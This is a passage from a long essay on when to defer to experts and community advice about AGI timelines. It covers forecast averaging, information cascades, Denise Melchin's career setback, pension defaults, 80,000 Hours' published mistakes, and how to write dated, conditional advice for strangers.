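Expertise about AI helps much less with questions about values. Someone can know how fast computing power is growing and have no special insight into how much of his life he owes to strangers. Moral philosophers have thought about that for longer than he has, and he should hear their arguments. But nothing that happens in 2029 will show which of them was right, so it is hard to tell whose judgement to trust. The answer also depends partly on what he wants. The couple who asked their priest in the 1980s about having a child could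 learn from him whether their church approved, but they had to work out for themselves how much they wanted one.

A general adviser may not have the facts needed to judge whether a career fits a particular person. *There is No EA Sorting Hat*, a post about choosing a career within effective altruism, points out that each person's life is full of specific factors. It recommends that people combine expert advice with their own hard work on the question and support from those who know their situation. The brother knows what he enjoys, but he can learn more about his fit by applying for jobs, because employers know better than he does how he compares with other applicants.

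### The argument for deferring

Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) argues for a very strong form of deference. Lewis imagines two people, Adam and Beatrice, who are equally good at identifying trees and have shared all their evidence about one. Adam is 80% sure it is an oak and Beatrice is 40% sure. An outsider who knew only this would have no reason to favour either of them, and so would say 60%.

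Lewis thinks Adam and Beatrice should say 60% too. Each finds their own reasoning more convincing, but that can't show who is right, since it is true of both. If Adam moves back towards 80% because he finds the leaf shapes so persuasive, he counts the same evidence twice, since the leaf shapes were already his reason for saying 80%.

Larger groups do better still. If people's errors are independent, the average of *n* guesses has a typical error √*n* times smaller than a single guess, so averaging a hundred guesses makes it ten times smaller. When some people are much better informed, their views should count for more. Lewis compares an amateur to a sundial and an expert to an atomic clock, since someone who has read the clock learns almost nothing more from the sundial.

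Many cases fall between those two. If the errors are independent, the best weight for each estimate is proportional to 1 divided by the square of its typical error. If a forecaster's typical error is half the brother's, the forecaster's estimate gets 80% of the weight and the brother's gets 20%. To use invented figures, if the forecaster's median for AGI is 4 years away and the brother's is 14, the combined estimate is 6 years. If the brother formed his view mostly by reading that forecaster, his estimate should get less than 20%.

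People who reject expert opinion often point to a flaw in the experts, such as bad incentives. Lewis argues that they must also show that their own judgment is better. Employees of AI companies may talk up AGI because they own shares, but a student who spends every evening on AI forums could be just as biased and will usually know less.

The AGI forecasts described earlier run from 2027 to 2050, though for somewhat different milestones. Lewis recommends having little confidence in any answer when experts disagree, so this argument doesn't lead to a single date. Someone who followed his advice would consider a wide range of dates plausible, much as Ord recommends, and would be suspicious of a friend who was sure of 2029.

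Lewis would defer on moral questions as well. He accepts that this makes people slower to recognise moral catastrophes such as slavery, but he thinks it more often stops them being swept along by mistaken sentiment. Even if he is right, people with good moral judgement are much harder to identify than forecasters with good records. He makes an exception for tastes and personal circumstances. If Adam works best to Bach and Beatrice to Beethoven, neither would gain from moving towards the other's choice.

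### When a hundred forecasters count as two

Averaging forecasts works well only if the forecasters make different mistakes. If the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is *ρ*, the average of *n* forecasts is only as accurate as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. With a hypothetical correlation of 0.5, averaging a hundred forecasts is about as accurate as averaging two independent ones.

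Some correlation is inevitable because forecasters read each other. In an October 2022 survey about whose AI timelines they relied on, 91 users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum most often named themselves and the forecaster Ajeya Cotra. Cotra has since written that she defers heavily to Ryan Greenblatt and to engineers at METR and Redwood Research. So if someone hears similar dates from Greenblatt, Cotra and three of Cotra's readers, those dates may come mostly from Greenblatt and his colleagues.

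Counting the same view repeatedly can change a decision. Suppose the 30-year-old averages her own 20% chance of an ordinary future with an economist's 45% and a newsletter's 5%. She gets 23%, which is above her break-even chance of 10%, so she pays into her pension. Then nine friends who read the newsletter repeat its 5% forecast to her, which gives her no new evidence. If she counts each of them separately, the average falls to 9.6% and she stops paying in.

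Forecasters are also self-selected. Someone who looked into AGI in 2015 and decided it was a century away probably worked on something else, while someone who thought it was close may have made it their career. Lewis partly discounts philosophers of religion for a similar reason, since people who already believe in God are more likely to take up the subject.

Asking a wider group can give a very different answer. *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told* reports that the median expert in surveys up to 2023 gave full automation a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Those surveys are now old, and a wider group may have thought less about the question. The LessWrong writer Raemon, in *Taking AI Risk Seriously* (2018), suspected that AI researchers who put AGI decades away had no real model behind their answers, because the average answers changed so much with the wording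 of the question. Forecasters who changed their minds, or whose conclusions are awkward for them, may be more helpful, because they did not simply find what they expected.

Someone who copies only a forecast's conclusion also lacks the reasons needed to update it. The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 depends on METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress and on no substantial slowdown occurring. A reader who knows this can change her own forecast as soon as governments agree on a pause or METR revises its figure. If she remembers only the date, she has to wait to hear a new one, and may still be repeating "2027" after the forecasters have dropped it.

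### How sensible people copy a mistake

Raemon admitted that a "somewhat embarrassing chunk" of a ten-to-twenty-year timeline came from what respected, smart people seemed to think, and that those people might be in a "runaway information cascade". The term comes from economics, where Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch showed in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992) how people who all reason well can still follow each other into the wrong choice.

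In a simple hypothetical case, students decide one after another whether to leave their courses for AI safety work. Leaving is either right for all of them or wrong for all of them, with equal odds at the start. Each student has private evidence that points the right way 70% of the time. Each can see what earlier students did, but not why.

1. The first student follows her own evidence.
2. The second can tell from her choice what her evidence was. If his own agrees, he does the same. If it disagrees, the two cancel out and he tosses a coin.
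3. If the first two both left, the third leaves whatever her own evidence suggests. The first student must have had evidence for leaving and the second probably did, and together that outweighs hers.
4. The fourth learns nothing from the third, who would have left anyway. He is in the same position as she was, so he leaves too, and so does everyone after him.

The same happens in reverse if the first two both stay. If they choose differently, their evidence cancels out and the third student is in the same position as the first.

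The first student is right 70% of the time. When he is, the second also chooses correctly if his own evidence is right, or if it is wrong but the coin flip favors the first student's choice, which gives 0.7 + 0.3/2 = 85%. So after two students, the line has settled on the right choice with a probability of 0.7 × 0.85 = 59.5% and on the wrong one with a probability of 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7/2) = 19.5%. In the other 21% of cases it is still open. Every later pair divides the open cases in the same proportions, so the line ends up wrong 19.5/(59.5 + 19.5) = 24.7% of the time.

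| How people decide | Chance of the wrong choice |
|---|---|
| One student, on her own evidence | 30% |
| A long line, seeing only earlier choices | 25% |
| The same line, if the first student's evidence is 71% reliable | 29% |
| A majority vote of 21 students who judge independently | 3% |

The thousandth student does barely better than the first because the students see only each other's choices, not the evidence behind them. If all thousand had shared their evidence, they would have been almost certain of the right answer.

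The 71% row shows how much harm a slightly better-informed leader can do. The second student now trusts the first a little more than himself, so he copies her, and so does everyone else, leaving the whole line relying on one person's evidence. In a later review, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues describe how judges in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted in reverse order of seniority so that the junior ones couldn't copy the senior ones. Friends comparing timelines could also let the most junior person speak first, or all write down their numbers before anyone speaks.

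Cascades depend on people having only a few options, so the 25% doesn't estimate how likely AGI forecasters are to be wrong. As the review explains, if people can adjust their actions slightly, even a small adjustment reveals something about their private evidence. A forecaster who moves her median from 2033 to 2032 reveals a little of what she has seen, and she often also publishes her reasons. The model better describes the choices people watch their friends make, such as leaving a degree, emptying a pension or moving to San Francisco.

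In laboratory versions of this game, people copy each other less than they should. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) combined 13 experiments, with 29,923 decisions by 2,813 participants according to the blog post *The Wisdom Of Others*. The average participant went against their own evidence only when the odds that it was wrong were better than 2 to 1, and lost money as a result. In a comment on the paper, Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) object that Weizsäcker's test can find mistakes where there are none, because he estimated probabilities that the participants had already been told.

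If Weizsäcker is right, real cascades should start later than the model predicts. When the third student sees two others leave and her own evidence points to staying, the odds that her evidence is wrong are only about 1.3 to 1, so a typical participant would stay. Staying makes her slightly more likely to be wrong, but it lets the fourth student infer which way her evidence pointed. Outside the laboratory, though, people may also copy their friends to be liked or to show loyalty, and these experiments can't measure that effect.

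### Keeping two numbers

A person can defer to others without contributing to a cascade if she keeps track of what she would think on her own. *Independent impressions* (Aird, 2021) defines an independent impression as what someone would believe if she ignored the fact that other people disagree with her. It can include other people's reasons, as far as she knows them, but not the mere fact that they hold a view. Her overall view also takes that fact into account.

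Lewis also recommends keeping your own impression separate from the belief you reach after hearing other people's views, and illustrates the problem with mixing them. Suppose Beatrice thinks there is a 40% chance that a tree is an oak. She hears that Adam is 80% sure, moves to 60%, and reports only the 60%. Charlie, whose own impression is 40%, averages the three figures and gets 60%. This counts Adam's view one and a half times, because Beatrice's 60% is already the average of his figure and hers. If she had reported her original 40%, Charlie would have got 53%.

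The more useful forecast to share is often different from the one to act on. A reader of Lewis's essay simulated a crowd guessing a cow's weight one at a time, with each person averaging their own estimate with the earlier guesses. The more people relied on the crowd, the more slowly it approached the true weight. Yet each person's guess was most accurate when the earlier guesses counted for about 78% of the average, a figure that depends on the reader's assumptions. The conflict disappears if everyone reports the impression they formed on their own but acts on the view they reach after considering other people's, because the crowd still gets each person's evidence and each person still benefits from the crowd.

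Greenblatt does something close to this. In his reply to Ord's *Broad Timelines*, he explained that the probabilities he usually states are closer to his view before he defers to others, to avoid "deference cascades". Deferring makes his timeline a bit wider and its median a bit later, but it also raises his probability of AGI arriving very soon. He adds that he can't fully separate his own view from the deferring one, because he formed his views by talking to a lot of people. Because he reports mostly his own view, he is a better source for Cotra than if he had already averaged in everyone else's, including hers.

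Most people don't have time to form their own impression of AGI. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* (2022), Sam Clarke asks them to say whom they are relying on, and how, instead of just quoting a median. Clarke would be happy for people to say that they have no independent view and don't know whom to defer to. That answer avoids making anyone's forecast seem better supported than it is, even if it sounds feeble.

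A commenter on Clarke's post argued that when an expert gives technical reasons for a date, listeners may think the reasons persuaded them when they are really deferring to the expert. Clarke admitted to having done this a lot. To check whether she is doing it too, the 30-year-old can ask whether the same reasons would have convinced her if a stranger had used them to support a date twenty years later. *Six Roles for Inclination*, a philosophy paper, argues that groups can be more accurate when people keep track of what seems right to them, even if they think the experts are probably correct. Her own impression can therefore be useful to others even when she doesn't trust it enough to base her pension decisions on it.

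### Denise Melchin's two years without a proper job

Denise Melchin's *My mistakes on the path to impact* (2020) describes what can happen to someone who defers to others on nearly everything. She joined the effective altruism community in 2012, shortly before starting a mathematics degree in Germany. Over the next few years she gave up political work because she thought the community saw little value in it, stopped trying for good grades, and spent much of her time volunteering. She expected a job at one of the community's organisations after she graduated.

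In 2018 she applied for about seven jobs, all at such organisations. She reached the last stage four times but wasn't hired. One employer offered her a three-month trial, then found it couldn't get her a visa. She spent more than two years unemployed or underemployed, and for much of that time she cried about her situation every week. In January 2020 she started an entry-level job as a data analyst in the British civil service. She stopped feeling miserable almost immediately, and by November she had been promoted.

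Melchin felt that the effective altruism community was mainly telling her to defer to others rather than trust her own judgement, but nobody told her whom to defer to. So she deferred to a vague idea of what "the community" thought. From about 2015, people in the community often said that effective altruism was short of talented people, and she took this to mean that organisations would have a job for her. She now thinks she should have read what 80,000 Hours had actually written, which included advice to keep options open and have backup plans.

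Her biggest mistakes were about whether general claims and advice applied to her. The organisations may well have needed more talent, but that didn't show that they needed her. The community's advice to take more risks was meant for graduates with strong credentials and no responsibilities, whereas she had dependents and, by her own account, weak credentials. One reader similarly argued that 80,000 Hours has good reason to worry about doing accidental harm, because thousands of people follow its advice, but that a graduate choosing her first job has much less reason to.

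She also drew conclusions from very little evidence. If each of her seven applications had a 10% chance of success (an invented figure), there would be a 48% chance that all seven failed. She wondered whether something was seriously wrong with her, when she mainly needed to apply for more jobs. She learned what she was good at only by working, which showed her how good other people were at the same tasks.

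This is one person's account, and she warns that her analysis is probably a bit misguided. Luck also mattered, since with a different passport she might have got the job, and then she would have had little reason to write about deferring too much. But with poor grades and no other plan, she would still have taken a big risk without noticing it.

Advice often loses its conditions as people pass it on. Raemon reports that the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch told people with three years' savings to quit their jobs and study AI full time. Someone who heard only "quit your job" at a party would miss the conditions. Critch meant enough savings to live on comfortably, and his advice was for people who could already direct their own studies and weren't in the middle of something just as important. He expected them to need between six months and two years, not the full three.

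### When to defer

Before acting on someone else's conclusion, a person can ask:

1. **Would the right answer be the same for anyone who asked?** If it depends on what she wants or what she is like, the adviser can supply evidence but shouldn't make the decision.
2. **What does the adviser know that she doesn't?** It helps if they have made earlier predictions that could have turned out wrong.
3. **How many separate sources are there?** People who got their view from the same place count once.
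4. **What would change the adviser's mind?** If she doesn't know, she won't notice when the advice has expired.
5. **What happens if the advice is wrong?** The harder a choice is to undo, the more of the reasoning she should check for herself.

The 30-year-old can mostly defer to forecasters on when AGI will arrive, because the answer is the same for everyone and forecasters know more than she does. She can also compare groups of forecasters that disagree, and check for updated forecasts next year. But how much she minds being poor at 70 is for her to decide.

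Her brother has less reason to trust his friend's forecast. The friend may know a lot about AI, but 2029 is one date from one person, who could have got it from the same forecasts his sister reads. He should ask her how she arrived at it and what would make her change it. Her view of his fit for the job adds evidence he lacks if she has read his code and thinks her team would interview him, but not if she tells every computer science graduate to apply.

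Critch also suggests writing a plan down and showing it to two to four people who think differently. The brother could show his to the friend, to a lecturer who has supervised doctoral students, and to his sister, who knows how he copes with rejection. He should get each person's opinion before sharing what the others thought. Meanwhile he can send off the job applications and keep his place on the doctorate until an employer makes him an offer.

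## Whether a community should issue standard advice, and how

The friend who told the brother to forget his doctorate has told a dozen other graduates the same thing this year. Her AI safety group now wants to put the advice on a web page for anyone with short timelines. She knew something about each graduate she advised, but most of the page's readers will be strangers to her.

The page would give default advice, a ready-made plan for people who will not work out a detailed one themselves. Such advice could help thousands of people who would otherwise do nothing, but it could also lead thousands to make the same mistake.

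### The 2021 call for standard advice

A LessWrong user asked for default advice about money in *We need a standard set of community advice* (2021). The user began with Bitcoin, which members of the rationalist community had heard about very early, though few of them got rich from it. The user didn't want to read one day that, after decades of warning, only 9% of readers had made $1,000 or more from AGI.

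A commenter objected that cryptocurrency had made the community as a whole far richer. The writer replied that a very small number of people had made most of that money, and that the biggest winner, Vitalik Buterin, joined the community only after he had started Ethereum. Both can be right, since the commenter was describing the community's total wealth and the writer was describing its typical member. Default advice is for the typical member, who hears a good idea and doesn't act on it. But people remember Bitcoin because its price rose. If a community had told its members to buy into every promising idea it heard early, they would also have lost money on ideas that nobody talks about now.

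The writer also assumed that most people won't make their own plan, and compared default advice to an index fund. Someone who thinks markets are efficient can buy a cheap fund, and the writer thought people who expect AGI should have something equally easy. The same commenter would "rather have correct advice" than default advice, and pointed out that an index fund is a sensible purchase whatever the buyer believes. A fund focused on AGI beats it only if the buyers know something that market prices don't yet reflect. That is a good objection to making AI shares the default, but not to defaults in general, because "buy an index fund" is itself default advice and is correct for many people.

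A more promising idea in the 2021 post is that a group can remove obstacles that are burdensome for each member but trivial for the group. With Bitcoin, a few people could have bought coins in bulk and distributed them, leaving others to judge only the investment's risk and return. With AGI, the obstacle is often paperwork. Suppose 500 people would each need 10 hours to understand when they can take money out of a pension, a total of 5,000 hours. If one person spends 100 hours writing an explanation that the others can read in an hour, the total falls to about 600 hours. Kaufman's explanation of US retirement accounts is already such a resource. It is useful to people with any timeline, because they can share the work without reaching the same conclusion.

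Finally, the writer hoped that early investors could set norms that reward safer companies. The advice might warn against companies with no strong alignment team, or with no plan for races between developers that could compromise safety. Large funds might one day adopt similar guidelines, since BlackRock, which then managed $8.67 trillion, had begun to sell its fossil fuel investments to attract clients worried about climate change. The writer saw only a small chance of this, and added that people may ignore the guidelines if they exclude the company most likely to build AGI. A small saver's purchases barely affect what a big company does, so any influence on companies would depend almost entirely on large funds copying the guidelines.

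### What the objections rule out

Another commenter thought that nobody knew enough about the route to AGI for a guide to be much use. The discussion supports this, since one participant thought that Vicarious, a private start-up, was doing more work relevant to AGI than anyone else, and it isn't among the leading AI companies today. A 2021 list of recommended companies would now be out of date, but advice to keep an emergency fund would still be sound because it doesn't depend on who builds AGI or how.

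Differences between readers are a bigger problem, even in a small community. One commenter said that many members had already staked their careers, free time and hopes on AGI, and suggested they bet against it in case it never came. That could be right for an AI safety researcher, but a programmer who would lose his wages to AGI needs the opposite bet. Another participant wanted money just before AGI, to spend on making it safe, and didn't expect money to be much use afterwards, whereas the 30-year-old wants hers when she is 70.

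The 2021 post proposed tiers of advice based on how much effort people wanted to make. At the lowest tier, someone would open a brokerage account and buy one recommended fund. At the highest, they would read a summary of each company that alignment researchers regarded well, with links to more information. These tiers would save people time, but they would not tailor the advice to people's jobs, so a programmer and a safety researcher who each had one free afternoon would buy the same fund.

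*Feel powerless about AI risk?* (Wiblin, 2026) divides readers by what they can do. Wiblin is delighted if people can work on the problem full time, but most can't, so he offers them seven projects that fit around the rest of their lives. That seems a better way to begin, because the right advice depends on what the reader can do.

### What happened when employers chose a default

Pension schemes provide good evidence on how people respond to defaults. Under automatic enrolment, an employer signs new staff up to the pension unless they opt out. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied its effect on saving in 401(k) accounts. Automatic enrolment more than doubled participation among new employees, according to Chicago Booth's *Savings in America*.

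But many of those employees kept the contribution rate and fund their employer had picked, although few people hired under the old system had chosen that combination. Madrian and Shea attribute this to inertia and to employees treating the default as investment advice. Many missed out on part of their employer's matching contribution, as Chicago Booth points out, and on funds that might have grown faster. The economics website Econlib also quotes Madrian and Shea as saying that in their earlier simulations, automatic enrolment could lower total saving after only a few years.

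A scheme can have more members but less money. In an invented example, a company has 100 workers with equal pay. The default contribution is 3% of pay, and workers who choose for themselves contribute 8%.

| | Workers paying 8% | Workers paying 3% | Share of total pay saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, workers must opt in | 40 | 0 | 3.2% |
| Year 1, automatic enrolment | 20 | 65 | 3.6% |
| Year 3, workers must opt in | 60 | 0 | 4.8% |
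| Year 3, automatic enrolment | 30 | 60 | 4.2% |

By the third year, automatic enrolment has brought in 30 workers who would have saved nothing, but another 30 who would have saved 8% are saving only 3%. If the same workers had stayed at the default regardless of its level, any default above 4% would have raised total saving. So correct advice and default advice are only partly alternatives. A default has to be closer to correct than a suggestion to a friend, because so many people will keep it.

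The friend's web page would have less influence than an employer, because a worker joins the pension by doing nothing, whereas a reader has to act on the advice. The page therefore won't double the number of people who prepare for AGI. But inertia could be just as strong once a reader has acted. Someone who buys a recommended fund in 2026 may still own it in 2036, even if the group stopped recommending it in 2028. A guide could therefore have only a little of the benefit of automatic enrolment but much of the harm.

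### When everyone makes the same mistake

Even good advice can make a group more fragile. Suppose ten friends each choose their own investments, and each has an independent 20% chance of losing half their savings. The chance that at least five of them lose half is about 3%. Now suppose they all follow a guide that reduces each person's risk to 10%. Each friend is safer, but if the guide is wrong they all lose together, so the chance that at least five lose half rises to 10%. That matters if they are relying on each other for a loan or a spare room.

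For people with the altruistic aim, coinciding plans can be wasteful even if the forecast is right. Suppose 1,000 people can work on fast projects, which help only if AGI comes soon, or slow ones, which help only if it comes later. They put the chance of AGI coming soon at 60%. As more people join either kind of project, each adds less, so that four times as many people achieve only twice as much. (In the table, the result is the square root of the number of people, and all the figures are invented.)

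| People on fast projects | People on slow projects | Result if AGI comes soon | Result if it comes later | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 31.6 | 0 | 19.0 |
| 700 | 300 | 26.5 | 17.3 | 22.8 |
| 500 | 500 | 22.4 | 22.4 | 22.4 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 31.6 | 12.6 |

Advice to work on fast projects because AGI will probably come soon is right for the first person who hears it but wrong for the thousandth, who would add about 0.01 units on fast projects and 0.4 as the first person on slow ones. Dividing people between the two kinds of project matters much more than the exact split, since 500 people on each does almost as well as 700 and 300.

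The best split depends on leverage. If success in the early case counted twice as much, 900 people should work on fast projects, and if it counted four times as much, about 970 should. So someone who accepts Greenblatt's argument that short timelines give people more leverage can reasonably want a large majority of the community, though not all of it, to work on fast projects.

Toby Ord thinks that how a community spreads its work matters even more than what any individual does about uncertain timelines. He wants governments and universities to prepare more for early AGI, but he suspects that people who already work on AI risk may have gone beyond hedging against it to betting on it. He isn't sure, because it is hard to see everyone's work at once. A commenter replied that these people hedge against early AGI badly, because too few people try to delay it and researchers who study problems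 other than alignment rarely explain how anyone would solve them in time. An adviser could help settle this by counting how many people do each kind of work, which individual readers can't easily do.

Members of a community also copy each other's careers more than they need to. In 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous contributors answer* (2020), one person complained that effective altruists treated only about ten career paths as legitimate when dozens could make a huge difference.

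A current dispute shows how blanket advice can go wrong in either direction. The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio addressed AI researchers in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). A year earlier, Joe Carlsmith had left Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models, as *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* explains (Carlsmith, 2025). If every safety-minded employee followed Bengio's advice, nobody inside the companies would be left to object to a dangerous plan. Hardly anyone independent would remain to check the companies' claims if every safety researcher made Carlsmith's move. Someone who thinks the companies should not be building these systems at all can still want everyone to leave, but that argument depends on whether the work is wrong and whether staying helps the companies, not on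 the balance between insiders and outsiders.

Members of a community also share its reputation. If thousands of people quit their jobs because a community told them AGI would arrive in 2029, and it doesn't, the public may stop listening to that community's other warnings. One of Ord's readers worries that if 2027 passes uneventfully, people will dismiss everyone connected with *AI 2027*.

### Advice that reaches the wrong people

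Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, suggests in *Should You Reverse Any Advice You Hear?* (Alexander, 2014) that a lot of advice is right for some people while the opposite is right for others. One person needs to hear that they are too hard on themselves, and another needs to stop making excuses. He adds that people enjoy groups that praise the traits they already have. His example is Objectivism, Ayn Rand's philosophy of rational self-interest, which can help people who neglect their own needs, as it helped a friend of his. But he thinks it more often attracts people who are already too selfish and makes them worse, while the people it could help are in charity groups that teach them to neglect themselves further.

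Suppose half the people in a country should take more risks and half should take fewer. A forum about AGI attracts 400 people who are too bold and 100 who are too cautious (these numbers are invented). Even if quitting their jobs would be good advice for half the country, a forum post that tells readers to do so will reach four people who should ignore it for every one who needs it.

Alexander suggests that readers test a piece of advice by asking whether roughly as many people need the opposite advice, and whether they chose to be in its audience, for example by following the blog that gives it. If both are true, they should take the opposite advice at least as seriously. The test doesn't apply to feedback about a reader personally, or to advice that suits practically everyone, such as not playing Russian roulette.

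He bases his belief that self-selection usually makes people worse on his own impressions and has no figures for it. But people who give advice for a living have noticed something similar. Alex Lawsen, discussing career mistakes on the 80,000 Hours podcast, said some listeners may need the opposite advice from most people. *You were (probably) linked here from some advice*, a page of general warnings for people who read advice online, describes a simpler version of the problem. People read many more blog posts telling them to start a blog than telling them not to, because people who decide against blogging don't write posts.

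Readers have to apply Alexander's test themselves, but writers can make it less necessary by giving a target instead of a direction. "Save more" pushes every reader the same way, including those who already save too much. If the advice is "Keep six months' spending where you can reach it", spenders can see that they should save and anxious savers can see that they can stop, so the writer doesn't need to know who is reading. "Take more risks" is harder to turn into a target, which is a good reason to leave it out of a guide for strangers.

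### 80,000 Hours' record

80,000 Hours has given career advice for about 15 years and is influential. In the 2024 survey of effective altruists, 59% of respondents named it as important in getting them involved, according to 80,000 Hours. 34% named it among the biggest influences on their ability to do good, second only to personal connections. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* adds that a survey of 91 organisations found about 181 more people who had got a position through its job board.

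These figures are probably too favorable to 80,000 Hours. The survey leaves out people who disliked the advice and never joined the movement, and 80,000 Hours admits that its review is more positive than it would otherwise have been. It has also overestimated its influence before. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, contacted some of the people whose career changes it had counted among its greatest successes and asked what would have happened without it. Several gave it a much smaller role than it had claimed. 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes* reports Cotra's estimate that it had overstated its effect on the changes it tracked by a factor of two.

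Staff at 80,000 Hours held 1,317 advising calls in 2024, while its website had 6.6 million visits, about 5,000 for each call. Most readers therefore get advice from someone who knows nothing about them, and this has caused several of the mistakes 80,000 Hours lists.

80,000 Hours encouraged young people in its career guide to build career capital. By 2017, staff had noticed that some keen readers were going into consulting and technology start-ups as a result, although 80,000 Hours thought these were rarely the best start for people focused on its top problems. It planned to clarify its position in January 2018 and rewrite the guide later that year. It drafted two long articles but published neither, because the person writing them ran out of time. The old page continued to misrepresent its views, and staff put a warning on it a year later than they should have. They had hundreds of old pages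 to look after and the equivalent of one full-time person for written content.

Readers also hear a stronger message than the adviser intends. In early 2020 a staff member at 80,000 Hours asked several highly engaged effective altruists how the organisation ranked AI careers against its other long-term priorities. They overestimated how much it valued AI careers relative to those priorities by a factor of 2 to 5. Staff were wary of publishing a blunt correction and made gentler changes instead, because an earlier post about earning to give (taking a well-paid job in order to donate) had spread in a much stronger form than they meant. By July 2022 they thought their recent articles were more likely to understate than overstate how much AI mattered to them, and 80,000 Hours narrowed its focus to AGI in 2025.

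Anyone who acted on the exaggerated message in 2019 therefore ended up close to the 2025 advice, but not because 80,000 Hours steered them there. Todd told 80,000 Hours that he almost wishes he had worked on AI around 2016, when the organization first encouraged people to. He had stayed with effective altruism partly because people who want to do good in general can switch causes when the evidence changes.

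Other mistakes were errors of judgement. 80,000 Hours cited Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, as a good example of earning to give until FTX collapsed in November 2022 and prosecutors charged him. In one advising call before 2019, it was too relaxed about the dangers of some biology research, and the person it advised published work they later regretted. In early 2018, experts told staff to recommend AI safety research only to people who could get into one of the top three machine-learning doctoral programmes, but 80,000 Hours later relaxed that to the top ten. Some people it had advised in 2017 were still following older recommendations, and staff weren't sure enough of the new ones to tell them to switch. Fortunately, the degree was good preparation for several other careers.

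80,000 Hours publishes its failures in more detail than most advisers do, so it can look worse than organisations that have made the same mistakes without reporting them. Nobody knows how its readers would have done without it. Its record does suggest that writing a guide takes less work than keeping it accurate. A group that can't keep checking its pages should write fewer of them.

### Where existing guides agree

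Several people have already written advice of the kind the friend has in mind. Their recommendations compare like this:

| Decision | Common ground | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Saving | Have some savings | Todd would save more than usual, Mowshowitz would keep saving for retirement, and John-Clark Levin would spend more now |
| Borrowing | Levin and Mowshowitz warn against reckless debt | Todd and Mowshowitz see advantages in a long fixed-rate loan |
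| Having children | Mowshowitz and Norman think it can be worthwhile despite the risk | Levin would not rush |
| Household preparation | Levin and Norman favour cheap precautions | Todd would also consider a safe place outside the city |
| Early career | Todd and Jurkovic would apply now for jobs that matter | Todd would usually have people under 24 build skills first, while Jurkovic would skip stepping stones |

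The guides agree most on steps that are small or easy to undo, and disagree on large commitments whose value depends on when AGI arrives. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the writers belong to overlapping communities and read each other, and Norman's guide recommends Levin's. Still, the middle column is a reasonable first draft of standard advice for a group that wants to help strangers. The right-hand column shows which choices the group would need to explain rather than make for them.

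### How to write advice for strangers

The friend should start by stating the forecast that her advice assumes. The strategy page of 80,000 Hours (2026) gives a date of "likely by 2040", and possibly much sooner, for AI that can do the most economically valuable cognitive tasks. According to a footnote, staff chose conservative timelines to keep the page current for longer, and readers shouldn't treat them as the staff's latest view. That is honest, but readers still can't tell which forecast the advice depends on. A forecast labelled with the date it was made would be more useful, even if it were old.

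Ord warns that giving a single year for AGI's arrival would mislead people, because many would take it as a promise. One of his readers suggested giving a median and a range, and another replied that this would confuse most of his friends. A guide can avoid the problem by stating only the probability that matters for the decision. For a pension, that is the probability that life will still be ordinary when the reader retires.

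The guide should also say who the advice is for, using criteria that readers can check, such as their age, their savings, whether anyone depends on them and whether they need a visa. Denise Melchin, for example, could have seen straight away that advice for graduates without dependents wasn't for her. 80,000 Hours aims at English speakers, typically aged 18 to 45, who are unusually able and open to its way of thinking. That description helps with planning a website, but most people can't judge reliably whether they are unusually able. The guide should put each condition in the same sentence as the advice, because people quote single sentences. 80,000 Hours also now counts the chatbots that serve its readers as part of its audience, and a chatbot may leave out a condition that appears three paragraphs later.

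The guide should separate robust steps from bets. A step is robust if it is worthwhile on both the shortest and the longest forecasts that serious people hold. Paying enough into a US pension to get a full employer match usually passes this test, because the match more than covers the penalty for taking the money out early. Locking money away for thirty years fails, because with a constant hazard rate, the 30-year-old's pension is worthwhile if the median for AGI is twenty years away but not if it is five. The guide can still describe the bet, but it should give the break-even chance and let readers decide whether their own estimate is above or below it.

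A guide's writers should declare their interests, including their employer, their funders and any AI shares they own. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies. Readers can't judge whether this is true of a particular guide's writers unless the writers disclose their ties. Carlsmith disclosed that he had shown his essay to the communications staff of his old and new employers before publishing it, which let readers allow for any influence.

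Recommending shares in small companies requires particular care, because readers' purchases can move the price. If 5,000 readers each invested $10,000, they would buy $50 million of shares. That would make little difference to a company worth $3 trillion, but it is a quarter of the value of a company worth $200 million. A writer who already owned shares in the smaller company could make a lot of money from the advice.

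Finally, each piece of advice needs an expiry date. METR's estimate made the AI Futures Project's forecasts out of date in less than three months, so a bet that relied on them needed checking just as quickly. Six months is probably long enough for advice that depends on a forecast, while an explanation of pension rules might last until the law changes. After its trouble with career capital, 80,000 Hours planned to have a warning appear automatically on old articles unless someone confirmed they were still accurate. This is a good default because readers are warned even if everyone forgets about the page.

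Here is how the friend's advice to graduates might look under these rules, with invented details:

| Part of the entry | What she might write |
|---|---|
| Dates | Written 5 December 2026. Do not use after 5 June 2027. |
| Forecast | A 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2029, and a 25% chance that it has not arrived by the end of 2036. |
| Who it is for | Computer science graduates with no dependents who could live for six months without pay. |
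| Robust step | Spend a month applying for AI safety jobs. Keep any university place you have until an employer makes you an offer. |
| Bet | Give up a funded doctorate for a job. If the doctorate would triple your output, this pays off only if your useful years end before about mid-2034. |
| Interests | I work for an AI safety group that is trying to hire graduates. |

A graduate who expects 25 useful years can see from this that the bet is a poor one for him, and he can still send the applications.

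## Judging a plan before and after the results are in

The friend's advice to graduates expires on 5 June 2027. Her page gave AGI only a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2029, so six months without AGI would be little evidence that the advice was bad. A graduate who gave up a doctorate because of the advice may still tell her it was bad if AGI hasn't arrived by the expiry date.

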